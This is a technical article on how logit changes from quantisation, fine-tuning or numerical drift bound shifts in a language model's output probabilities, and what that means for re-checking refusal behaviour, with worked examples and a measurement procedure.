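# Bounds on How Far Logit Changes Can Move a Language Model's Outputs, and What They Show About Safety

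## Logits, output distributions and ways to compare them

Developers usually test a large language model for safety before releasing it, for instance by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Other people then often run an altered version. Some *quantise* the model, storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) at lower precision so that it fits on a laptop or phone. Others *fine-tune* it, training it further on their own data. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that phones and laptops usually run a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits rather than the version the developer evaluated, and that people assume without checking that the copy refuses the same requests.

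Anyone who wants to use the changed model therefore needs to know whether the original's test results still hold. Running every test again would answer this, but it takes less work to measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved and argue from that. Some mathematics supports this approach, since a limit on how much the model's internal scores change also limits how much its output probabilities change. The risk is that refusal can get worse while average quality stays acceptable, as Kadadekar found in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026).

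### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context (the prompt and whatever part of the reply already exists), the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. They can be any real numbers, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

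p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software then picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token according to the probabilities, so the word "that" would be drawn about 8% of the time. A setting called *temperature* (T) controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by T before it applies softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close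 to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

The output distribution depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every term exp(z_v) in the softmax by exp(c), and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request depends on a single token, "refuse" or "comply". The original model gives these tokens logits of 2.2 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The changed model gives them logits of 1.7 and 0.5, so their probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23. The *logit perturbation* δ, which is the changed model's logits minus the original's, is −0.5 for "refuse" and +0.5 for "comply". Its largest absolute entry is 0.5, and its range S (the largest entry minus the smallest) is 1. Adding 3 to both of the changed model's logits would raise the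 largest absolute entry to 3.5 but leave the probabilities and the range the same. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, therefore treat the range as the part of a logit change that can affect probabilities. If ε is a bound on the largest absolute entry, the range is at most 2ε.

The effect of this change on replies depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, both models refuse every time. With sampling at temperature 1, the chance of compliance rises from 10% to 23%. At temperature 0.5, it rises from 1.2% to 8.3%, which is a smaller increase in percentage points but a larger relative increase, about sevenfold.

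Real refusals usually take several tokens, but *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a setup fairly close to the two-token case. Its models are trained to open each reply with one of two special tokens, one for a refusal and one for an answer. The model refuses when the softmax probability of the refusal token is above a threshold set by the user. At a threshold of 0.8, the original model in the example above would refuse and the changed model would answer. The text after the opening token may not match it, so the paper still used a second model to judge whether a reply was a refusal.

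### Total variation and KL divergence

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Wu and Xu compute it by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all tokens and halving the sum. For the example this gives (0.13 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome (*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, 2026). A value of 0.13 means that the probability of any set of next tokens someone considers dangerous has risen by at most 13 percentage points.

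The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is an average of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. *Forward KL* takes the average under the original distribution p:

KL(p||q) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.77) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.23) ≈ 0.057.

*Reverse KL* takes it under the changed distribution q:

KL(q||p) = Σ_v q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)) = 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.9) + 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.1) ≈ 0.071.

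The unit is the *nat* because the logarithm is natural. Both quantities are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and neither has an upper limit. They are finite for language models because softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability. For whole texts, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) computes forward KL over the full vocabulary at each position and reports the mean over positions.

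The choice of which distribution to average under matters most for harmful tokens that the original model almost never produces. Suppose the probability of "comply" rises from 0.001 to 0.05. Forward KL is then about 0.046, slightly less than in the first example, because a token with a probability of 0.001 has almost no weight in an average under p. Reverse KL is about 0.148, twice the earlier figure, so the two measures rank the changes in opposite orders.

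None of these measures shows whether a change is an improvement. If we swap the labels in the first example, the original model complies with probability 0.90 and the changed model with probability 0.77. All three numbers stay the same, although the changed model now refuses more often than the original. *A Distributional Framework* makes the same point about a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which describes how much behaviour has changed. Judging whether the change is desirable takes further information.

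### What quantisation and fine-tuning do to the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list, which has sixteen values at 4 bits. In the main format that Kaya studied, the software splits the weights into groups of 64. For each group it stores a scale and an offset, which define sixteen evenly spaced values, and rounds each weight to the nearest one. Including the scales and offsets, the format uses 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 16 for the original. Other methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, write the same format but use sample data to choose the rounded values.

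Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, adjusting the weights so that this text becomes more probable. Because a large model has so many weights, people often train only a small set of added weights. The chapter *Transformers*, from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains a common way to do this, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices, and trains only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of AB is 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

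A change to a model affects its output only through the logits. The last layer produces the logits, and the later steps (dividing by the temperature, applying softmax and picking a token) use no weights. Suppose the original and changed models use the same vocabulary and decoding settings. If their logits in each context differ at most by a constant added to every logit, they produce every possible reply with the same probability, however different their weights are.

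Logits can also change when the weights do not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a program adds numbers affects the total, and different serving programs use different orders. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on prompts one at a time and then in batches of 50. The weights and the serving program stayed the same, but the largest change in any logit averaged 0.28.

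### Worst-case, random and structured changes

Suppose a thousand harmful requests all have the two-token distribution above, so the original model, sampling at temperature 1, complies with about 100 of them. Suppose also that the logit perturbation has a range of 1 on every request. The number of harmful replies from the changed model still depends on the pattern of the perturbation, about which researchers make quite different assumptions.

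A *worst-case* analysis assumes only the limit on size, so it allows the most damaging perturbation on every request. Even then, the changed model complies with at most about 230 of the thousand. This guarantee holds only if the limit on the logit change is valid, and deriving a valid limit from the weights is hard. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) derives one by following the rounding error in each layer through all the later layers, multiplying at each step by the most that the layer can magnify a change in its input. The product grows quickly with depth. In an illustrative case from *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), a factor of 1.5 for each of about 80 blocks multiplies to more than 10¹⁴, which makes the resulting limit useless. In practice someone has to measure the logit change, and the measurement covers only the contexts they tried. Even a valid limit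 can greatly overestimate KL divergence because, as *QAM-W* (2026) notes, quantisation error need not point in the direction to which the output distribution is most sensitive.

The *random-noise* assumption treats the perturbation as a draw from a distribution centred on zero. If a coin toss decides, for each request, whether the gap between the two logits widens or narrows by 1, the changed model complies with about 135 requests. This is more than the original 100, even though the noise averages zero, because compliance starts low and has more room to rise (to 23%) than to fall (to 4%). The assumption is common in work on quantisation. *WUSH* (2025) models a quantised value as the original plus uniform random noise one rounding step wide. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption to derive an error variance of Δ²/12, where Δ is the size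 of the step. It states that the weights must be spread roughly evenly within each step, which holds when there are many levels, though sixteen may not be enough. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) places the noise nearer the output, as a Gaussian error in the difference between a reward model's scores for two replies.

Some logit changes vary from run to run. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting the serving engine vLLM with the same weights changed up to 20 decisions in one model and up to 22 in another, while restarting the engine llama.cpp changed none.

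Rounding error is different because rounding the same weights by the same method always gives the same error. The same weight errors cause the logit perturbations in every context, so those perturbations can share a direction. In the example, they could all push towards compliance, which gives about 230 harmful replies, or all push towards refusal, which gives about 40. There is evidence that rounding produces regular shifts. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that rounding shifted decision margins in a small decision model by a nearly constant amount at each bit width, from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, with more scatter as the bit width fell. Zekun Wu and colleagues had proposed another regular pattern for sixteen language models, in which margins shrink roughly in proportion to their size.

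Kaya tested whether the structure of the rounding error matters for refusal. Kaya took the error E that 4-bit rounding adds to the weights of Llama-3.2-3B and built other versions of the model with errors of the same size: one with the sign of E reversed, three with its values shuffled within each group of 64, and three with Gaussian noise. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, the real 4-bit model complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. The six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged a drop of 1.1 points, with an interval that included zero. Reversing the sign gave an estimated rise of 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant on its own.

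Individual noisy versions of a model can be harmful even when the average change across them is near zero. Kaya's six versions ranged from a drop of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.5. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two noise draws of the same strength left a small model with accuracies of 38.6% and 33.4%. Once someone has drawn the noise and saved the weights, the error is fixed, and users get that one version rather than the average. The random-noise assumption is therefore safer for variation that occurs anew each time, such as the drift between restarts, than for one particular quantised file.

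Fine-tuning also produces a fixed change to the logits, structured by the training data. If the data contain many compliant replies to harmful requests, training pushes the logits towards compliance on many such requests, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

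## From a bound on the logits to a bound on the divergence

Suppose that in a given context the original model computes logits z and the changed model computes z + δ. The range of δ limits how far the next-token distribution can move. This limit holds for every z and every vocabulary size, so computing it requires only the range of δ.

### An exact formula for KL divergence

Softmax turns the added δ into a multiplication. The changed model's probability for token v is

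q(v) = p(v) exp(δ_v) / E_p[exp δ],

where E_p stands for the average under the original distribution, so E_p[exp δ] = Σ_u p(u) exp(δ_u). Each probability grows or shrinks by a factor exp(δ_v), and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln(p(v)/q(v)) = ln E_p[exp δ] − δ_v. KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio under p, so

KL(p||q) = ln E_p[exp δ] − E_p[δ].

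No approximation enters here. Adding a constant to every entry of δ raises both terms by that constant, and the difference stays the same.

In the two-token example, the original model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The worst change for safety within the limit ε = 0.5 sets δ to −0.5 for "refuse" and +0.5 for "comply". The average of exp δ is then 0.9 × 0.607 + 0.1 × 1.649 = 0.711, and its logarithm is −0.341. The average of δ is −0.4, so the KL divergence is −0.341 + 0.4 = 0.059. The earlier figure of 0.057 came from rounded probabilities. The probability of complying rises to 0.1 × 1.649 / 0.711 = 0.232.

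When δ is small, a simpler expression comes close. Expanding the logarithm in powers of δ cancels the first-order terms and leaves

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ Var_p(δ),

half the variance of δ when tokens are drawn from p. Two properties of KL divergence follow. A token counts in proportion to its probability, so a large error on a token that the model almost never produces adds little. And errors count only so far as they differ between tokens, since a shift that all likely tokens share has no variance. In the example the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09, which gives 0.045 instead of 0.059. The estimate is too low because the change favours the less likely token, and the variance increases as that token gains probability. Adding the third-order term, which is 0.012, brings the estimate to 0.057.

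The variance ignores the direction of the change. For that, a similar first-order formula gives the change in the probability of any set A of next tokens, such as all tokens that begin a compliant reply. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove it for an event that someone regards as misaligned behaviour. The change is approximately the covariance, under p, between the log-ratio of new to old probabilities and membership of A. Written out, this is

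q(A) − p(A) ≈ p(A) (1 − p(A)) × (average δ inside A − average δ outside A).

For "comply" this gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, compared with a true rise of 0.132. Reversing the signs of δ would change the covariance to −0.09 but leave the variance at 0.09.

### The range bound and its proof

The small-change formula is only an approximation, so it guarantees nothing for a perturbation of a given size. A guarantee comes from applying the same idea along a whole path from one model to the other. Let p_t be the distribution with logits z + tδ, where t runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the changed model), and let

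K(t) = ln E_p[exp(tδ)].

The first derivative K′(t) is the average of δ under p_t, and the second derivative K″(t) is its variance under p_t. The exact formula for KL divergence is K(1) − K′(0), and K(0) is zero. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder then gives

KL(p||q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{p_t}(δ) dt.

So KL divergence adds up the variance of δ along the path, with more weight on the distributions near the original.

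However the probabilities move along the path, this variance has a ceiling. All entries of δ lie in an interval of length S, so none is further than S/2 from the midpoint. The average squared distance from the midpoint is therefore at most S²/4, and the variance cannot exceed it, because the mean is the point that minimises average squared distance. This is Popoviciu's inequality. The weights 1 − t integrate to ½, so

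KL(p||q) ≤ S²/8 ≤ ε²/2.

The second step uses S ≤ 2ε. Wu and Xu prove the bound this way for two programs that run the same weights, but the argument does not depend on where δ comes from, so it applies equally to quantisation and fine-tuning.

The bound also holds for reverse KL, because swapping the two models replaces δ with −δ, which has the same range. Reverse KL is the integral of t × Var_{p_t}(δ) along the path, so it puts more weight than forward KL does on distributions near the changed model. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives this integral for a distribution over whole replies, with a reward for each reply in place of δ.

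In the example S is 1, so the forward and reverse KL divergences are each at most 0.125. The variance starts at 0.09 and rises to 0.178 as compliance becomes more likely. Forward KL is 0.059 and reverse KL is 0.073, because reverse KL gives more weight to the later, larger variances. Both are well below 0.125 because the variance stays below its maximum of 0.25, which occurs only when the two tokens are equally likely.

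An original model that was less sure of refusing would come much closer to the bound. With the same perturbation and a starting compliance probability of 0.42, the KL divergence is 0.123. For S = 1, no distribution over any vocabulary gives a larger divergence. For a fixed p, KL divergence is a convex function of δ, so it is largest when every entry of δ is at one end or the other of the allowed interval. The tokens then form two groups, one that moves up and one that moves down, and each group behaves like a single token. The two-token case is therefore the worst case in general, and improving the constant 1/8 would require a further assumption about p or δ.

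### Limits on individual probabilities

The range of δ also limits the change in each token's probability. In the formula for q(v), the numerator exp(δ_v) lies between the smallest and the largest value of exp δ. The denominator is an average of such values, so it lies in the same interval. The ratio of the two therefore satisfies

exp(−S) ≤ q(v)/p(v) ≤ exp(S).

With S = 1, no token's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2.72. Since no log-ratio exceeds S, the KL divergence cannot exceed S. This bound is tighter than S²/8 when S is above 8.

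A slightly stronger bound holds for the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For any set of tokens A, the perturbation multiplies the total weight of A by at most the largest value of exp δ, and the total weight of the other tokens by at least the smallest. The odds of A therefore rise by a factor of at most exp(S). In the example, the odds of complying rise from 1/9 to 2.72/9, the maximum the bound allows, so the probability of complying becomes 0.232.

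Total variation follows from the odds. Wu and Xu take A to be the set of all tokens whose probability rises, since total variation is the total amount by which they rise. They then look for the starting probability of A at which multiplying the odds by exp(S) adds the most. It is 1/(1 + exp(S/2)), and the increase there gives

total variation ≤ tanh(S/4) ≤ S/4.

For S = 1 the limit is 0.245, and a model reaches it when the probability of complying goes from 0.378 to 0.622. If only the KL divergence is known, Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). Substituting the KL bound of S²/8 gives S/4 again, so going through KL loses only the small difference between S/4 and tanh(S/4).

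| Quantity in the example | Actual value | Limit for S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Reverse KL | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Total variation | 0.132 | 0.245 |
| Probability of complying, new ÷ old | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| Odds of complying, new ÷ old | 2.72 | 2.72 |

For rare harmful tokens, the limit on the odds is by far the most informative of these. Suppose the original model complies with probability 0.001. A total variation of 0.245 would allow that probability to rise to 0.246, but the limit on the odds allows it to rise only to 0.0027. It is therefore better to apply a valid limit on the range of δ directly to the odds, because converting it first into KL divergence or total variation loses this information.

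### Measuring δ by its Euclidean norm

Several papers measure the logit change by its Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, study a form of training in which several parties send each other logits rather than weights or data. Each party can deliberately distort its logits so that the server cannot copy its model, and the paper limits the damage this does to the probabilities that the others learn from:

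KL(p||q) ≤ ¼‖δ‖².

Cohen and colleagues also prove this inequality. They adapt a language model by adding one fixed vector to its logits at every step, and use the inequality to bound how far the result is from the best possible adjustment. Both proofs treat KL divergence as the gap between ln Σ exp(z_v) and its tangent at the original logits, then bound the function's curvature.

The inequality also follows from the range bound. If a is the largest entry of δ and b the smallest, then S² = (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² ≤ 2‖δ‖², so S²/8 is at most ‖δ‖²/4. The Euclidean bound is therefore never lower than the range bound. The two bounds are equal when δ has one positive entry, one negative entry of the same size, and zeros elsewhere, as in the example, where both give 0.125. Subtracting the mean of δ from every entry first makes the norm as small as possible without changing any probability.

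The Euclidean bound is much looser than the bound based on the largest entry when many tokens have small errors. Wu and Xu switched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 32-bit arithmetic to BF16, a 16-bit number format, and compared the logits on 500 prompts. The model has 152,064 logits, and the norm of the change averaged 17.69. The Euclidean bound on the average KL divergence is therefore at least 17.69²/4, or about 78 nats, while the measured average was 0.0008. A limit of 78 nats excludes nothing in practice, since Pinsker's inequality only restricts total variation, which is at most 1, when the KL divergence is below 2. The largest absolute entry averaged only 0.257, for which ε²/2 is about 0.03. This is about forty times the measured value, but small enough to be useful.

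The Euclidean norm gives such a loose bound because it sums squared errors over the whole vocabulary, giving a token with a probability of one in a billion the same weight as the most likely token. It works better when the change affects only a few logits. Wan and colleagues add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a single logit and obtain an expected KL divergence of at most σ²/4. Even in this case, the range bound is half as large, at σ²/8, because S² equals ‖δ‖² instead of 2‖δ‖² when only one entry of δ is nonzero.

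### Independent random noise

Now suppose that every logit receives its own independent Gaussian error with mean zero and variance σ². The exact formula for KL divergence has two terms, and the second, E_p[δ], averages to zero over draws of the noise. For the first, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of exp δ_v over the noise is exp(σ²/2) for every token. Hence

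expected KL ≤ ln exp(σ²/2) = σ²/2.

Vocabulary size does not appear. The small-change formula gives a closer estimate. Averaging half the variance of δ over the noise gives

expected KL ≈ (σ²/2) (1 − Σ_v p(v)²).

The sum Σp² is the probability that two independent draws from the original model give the same token. When the model is confident, the sum is close to 1 and noise has almost no effect on the output. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82, so the expected KL divergence is 0.09σ².

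The worst-case bounds do grow with the vocabulary, because more draws produce more extreme errors. The largest of 150,000 Gaussian errors is typically about 4.5σ and the smallest about −4.5σ, so the range S is about 9σ. S²/8 is then about 10σ², twenty times the limit of σ²/2 on the expected value. The squared norm is about 150,000σ², so the Euclidean bound is 37,500σ². The table gives the values for σ = 0.1, first for a vocabulary of only "refuse" and "comply", and then for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens in which all tokens except those two have negligible probability.

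| Vocabulary | Expected KL | Typical range bound | Typical Euclidean bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 150,000 tokens | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 375 |

With 150,000 tokens, the largest absolute error for σ = 0.1 is usually about 0.46, nearly the same as the ε of 0.5 in the main example. But the KL divergence in the main example is 0.059, about 65 times as large as with the random noise. Perturbations with almost the same largest entry can therefore have very different effects. The largest random errors almost certainly fall on tokens that the model never produces, while the worst-case errors fall on the two tokens that matter and move their logits in opposite directions.

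Wu and Xu's measurements roughly fit the Gaussian estimate. Dividing the average norm of 17.69 by the square root of 152,064 gives a typical error of σ ≈ 0.045 per logit. The estimated KL divergence, σ²/2, is then 0.0010, and they measured 0.0008. When they also rounded the weights to 8 bits, the estimate is 0.018 and they measured 0.010. The estimate is too low for a switch between two ways of computing the model's attention layers in BF16, at 0.060 compared with a measured average of 0.081. One likely reason is that the errors there varied much more between prompts. A few prompts with very large errors raise the average KL divergence more than they raise the average norm.

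The assumption that the errors are independent is also doubtful. A language model computes each logit by taking the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. An error in the context vector therefore produces similar errors for tokens with similar vectors, so several tokens that begin a refusal could lose probability together. The limit of σ²/2 still holds when errors are correlated, because its proof uses only the distribution of each error separately. The closer estimate no longer holds, because an error shared by all tokens doesn't change the probabilities, while errors that split the likely tokens into two opposing groups change them more than independent noise would.

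Both results are averages over many draws of the noise, but a quantised file is a single draw. In the example with σ = 0.1, the error in the gap between the two logits has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the error in a particular draw is twice that, the KL divergence is about 0.0036, which is four times the expected value but still small. So for independent noise of this size, the variation between draws matters less than whether the errors are really independent.

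### Temperature

So far the temperature has been 1. At another temperature T, the perturbation becomes δ/T and its range becomes S/T. Wu and Xu state their bounds in this form:

KL(p||q) ≤ S²/(8T²) ≤ ε²/(2T²), and total variation ≤ tanh(S/(4T)).

At temperature T, the limits on ratios and odds become exp(S/T). Halving the temperature quadruples the limit on KL divergence. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that limit from 0.125 to 0.5.

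The actual KL divergence does not have to follow the bound. In the example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it slightly, from 0.059 to 0.051, because both models become more confident in the same token. It can instead rise sharply if the original model gives its top two tokens nearly equal probability. Suppose the logit for "refuse" is only 0.2 above the logit for "comply", and the same perturbation moves it to 0.8 below. At temperature 1, the probability of refusing falls from 0.55 to 0.31 and the KL divergence is 0.12. At temperature 0.1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.0003 and the KL divergence is 6.7. As T approaches 0, the probability of refusing approaches 1 in the original model and 0 in the changed model, and the KL divergence grows without limit, roughly as 0.8/T.

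A bound that depends only on S and T has to cover such near-ties, so it cannot stay small at low temperature. As T approaches 0, the bound on KL divergence goes to infinity and the bound on total variation goes to 1, the largest value total variation can take for any two distributions. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because an arbitrarily small δ can change the chosen token if the top two logits are close enough. A guarantee for greedy decoding therefore has to depend on the margin between those two logits as well as the size of the perturbation.

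### Top-k and top-p sampling

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before they sample. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Both methods set all other probabilities to zero and rescale those that remain. All the bounds above assume that the two models give nonzero probability to the same tokens. Wu and Xu note that softmax with finite logits always satisfies this assumption. Discarding a token can break it, because this is equivalent to setting the token's logit to minus infinity. If only one model discards the token, δ has an infinite entry, so its range is infinite too.

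Suppose the system in the example uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85. In the original model, "refuse" has a probability of 0.9 and reaches the threshold alone, so the system discards "comply" and always refuses. In the changed model, "refuse" has a probability of 0.768, so the system keeps both tokens and complies 23.2% of the time. Reverse KL is infinite, because the changed model can produce a token that has zero probability in the original after truncation. Forward KL is ln(1/0.768) = 0.264, more than twice the limit of 0.125 that holds without truncation. The probability of complying has risen from zero to 0.232, so no limit on the ratio of the two models' probabilities holds either.

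If both models keep the same tokens in a context, all the bounds apply again, because the kept tokens form a smaller softmax and the range of δ over them is no larger than before. When the kept tokens differ, the KL divergence between the full distributions still describes the models, but it no longer limits what a truncated sampler produces. Total variation remains meaningful after truncation because it never exceeds 1, but it can reach 1 under greedy decoding (top-k sampling with k = 1).

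### Why a small divergence does not mean a small logit change

All these bounds run in one direction, from the logits to the probabilities. The reverse inference fails because of rare tokens. If only one token's logit changes and its probability p(v) is very small, the exact formula reduces to

KL(p||q) ≈ p(v) × (exp(δ_v) − 1 − δ_v).

If a token has a probability of one in a million, lowering its logit by 10 gives a KL divergence of 0.000009, although the range bound for a perturbation of that size is 12.5. Raising its logit by 5 makes the token 148 times as likely and gives a KL divergence of about 0.00014, less than a fifth of the average that Wu and Xu measured after merely switching to 16-bit arithmetic. The token's probability is still only about 0.00015, but if it opens a harmful reply, the increase would be noticeable in a service that handles millions of requests.

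The same happens at higher probabilities. In the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL, raising compliance from 0.001 to 0.05 needs a perturbation with a range of about 4. But the forward KL is 0.046, lower than the 0.059 in the main example, where the range is 1. A small forward KL therefore does not show that the model's logits for rare harmful tokens have changed little.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, work out what it would take to reverse the inference. They subtract the mean logit from each model's logits and then average the squared Euclidean distance between the two models over contexts. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, this average is at most

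(4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL,

where KL is also an average over contexts. The factor is enormous for a language model. With 152,064 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/152,064, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, and the factor is then at least 87 million. An average KL divergence of 0.0008 would permit a typical logit distance of more than 260, compared with the 17.69 that Wu and Xu found. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities than 1/152,064, which makes the limit weaker still. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that it is informative only when KL divergence is about as small as τ. They also show that, apart from the logarithms, no better dependence on τ is possible.

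They are mainly concerned with whether similar outputs imply similar *internal representations*, the vectors that a model computes from its input before it produces logits. If two models give exactly the same probabilities in every context, and their representations use all available dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. A theorem from 2025, on which Nielsen and colleagues build, shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee even an approximate version of this result. Two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes although no invertible linear map brings their representations close together. The proof constructs such pairs using tokens with probabilities near zero, where large changes in the representations' geometry add almost no KL divergence.

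When two models' logits are close, their representations are close to being linear transformations of each other. Nielsen and colleagues quantify this with a standard measure that equals 1 when the representations are exact linear transformations of each other. They prove that the measure falls short of 1 by at most the squared logit distance divided by a constant. The constant is larger when the original model's logits vary more across contexts.

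They tested the difference with *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On SUB, an image dataset with labelled attributes, a student trained to minimise logit distance kept the attributes separable, so that a simple linear classifier could read them from its representations, but a student trained to minimise KL divergence did not. These are image models, and a distilled student can arrange its representations much more freely than a quantised copy, which inherits the original's weights. The result is still a warning for anyone who monitors a language model with a linear classifier trained on its internal vectors, because a small KL divergence between the original and the changed model does not guarantee that the classifier still works.

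A language model can keep learning while its outputs in selected contexts stay almost fixed. In *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 updates while requiring KL divergence to stay below 0.00002 at each of 2,048 protected positions in text. The most likely token stayed the same at all of them, but the model kept improving its predictions on other text. In a second experiment, Wang started two training procedures from states with identical logits at 2,560 protected positions but different trainable components. For the same squared size of update, one procedure improved predictions on other text 1.74 times as much as the other.

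## Measuring the divergence between two versions of a model

The formulas for KL divergence and total variation apply to one context at a time. A real comparison covers thousands of contexts, and its result depends on the choice of contexts and on the software that runs the models. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the original. Record its weights, number format, serving engine and *kernels* (the routines that carry out each operation on the processor), because all of these affect the logits.
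2. Choose the prompts and a fixed reply to each.
3. Run both models on this text by *teacher forcing*. Each model reads the text and computes logits at every position but never adds a token of its own, so both see identical contexts.
4. At each position, record the range of the logit perturbation δ and its largest absolute entry.
5. Compute KL divergence and total variation at each position.
6. Report the median, the high percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean, separately for each *slice* of prompts (a subset such as harmful requests).

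### Choosing the text

Forward KL is an average under the original model. For whole replies, that average covers the contexts as well as the next token, so the replies should be sampled from the original model at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p truncation. Reverse KL needs replies from the changed model. *Displacement Is Not Direction* offers both the original model's own replies and a set of curated answers, but takes its main figures from Wikipedia text in 512-token contexts. These figures describe ordinary prose and may not hold for harmful requests.

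A safety comparison on harmful requests needs replies sampled from both models. If the original model almost always refuses, teacher forcing on its replies reveals almost nothing about what the changed model does once a reply has started to comply. Replies sampled from the changed model include such contexts whenever it complies.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* includes a variant of the measurement that keeps the prompt as context but scores only the positions where the next token belongs to the reply. It leaves out predictions for prompt tokens because the user writes those tokens, so no one sees what the model predicted for them.

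Even an average over reply tokens can hide a large change. Suppose the choice between "refuse" and "comply" in the running example falls on the first token of a 100-token reply. The KL divergence is 0.059 on that token and zero on the other 99, so the mean is 0.0006. That is less than the 0.0008 that Wu and Xu measured from switching to 16-bit arithmetic alone. Reporting the divergence on the first few reply tokens separately avoids this problem.

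Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, drop the 5% of sequences with the largest values before averaging, because a few sequences can dominate a prediction of the mean. The trimmed average is a good estimate for a typical reply, but in a safety check the trimming could discard the replies that matter.

### Full vocabulary or only the likely tokens

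According to *Displacement Is Not Direction*, storing the original model's full output takes about 485 kilobytes per position for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million reply tokens. Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens reduces this to 480 bytes per position.

The result then depends on how the calculation treats the tokens left out. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* sums p ln(p/q) over the original's top 10 tokens and ignores the rest. This sum can be negative. If the top tokens have a total probability of 0.97 in the original and 0.98 in the changed model, and their relative proportions are unchanged, the sum is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.010. A *tail term*, which treats all the remaining tokens as one, adds 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.012 and brings the total to 0.002. With a tail term, the result is never negative, and it never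 exceeds the full KL divergence because merging tokens can only hide differences.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* instead rescales each model's top 60 probabilities to add up to 1. If one of the original model's top 60 tokens is missing from the changed model's list, the method sets that token's log-probability to −10. This keeps the result finite, but a token that drops from 60th to 61st place counts as if its probability had fallen to 0.000045.

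Rare harmful tokens are the main reason to keep more than the original model's top tokens. If such a token rises from 0.001 to 0.05, a list of the original's top 10 may omit it, and a tail term shows only that the remaining tokens have gained probability as a group. Recording the probabilities of certain tokens whatever their rank, such as those that often open a compliant reply, helps. Computing the range of δ requires every logit. If both models fit in memory, a program can avoid the storage problem by running them side by side, computing all the measures at each position, and then discarding the logits.

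Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization* reports one minus total variation, averaged over positions, as the *expected acceptance rate*. A value of 0.99 means that the two models pick the same token 99% of the time when their random draws are paired to agree as often as possible.

### Estimating KL divergence from likelihoods

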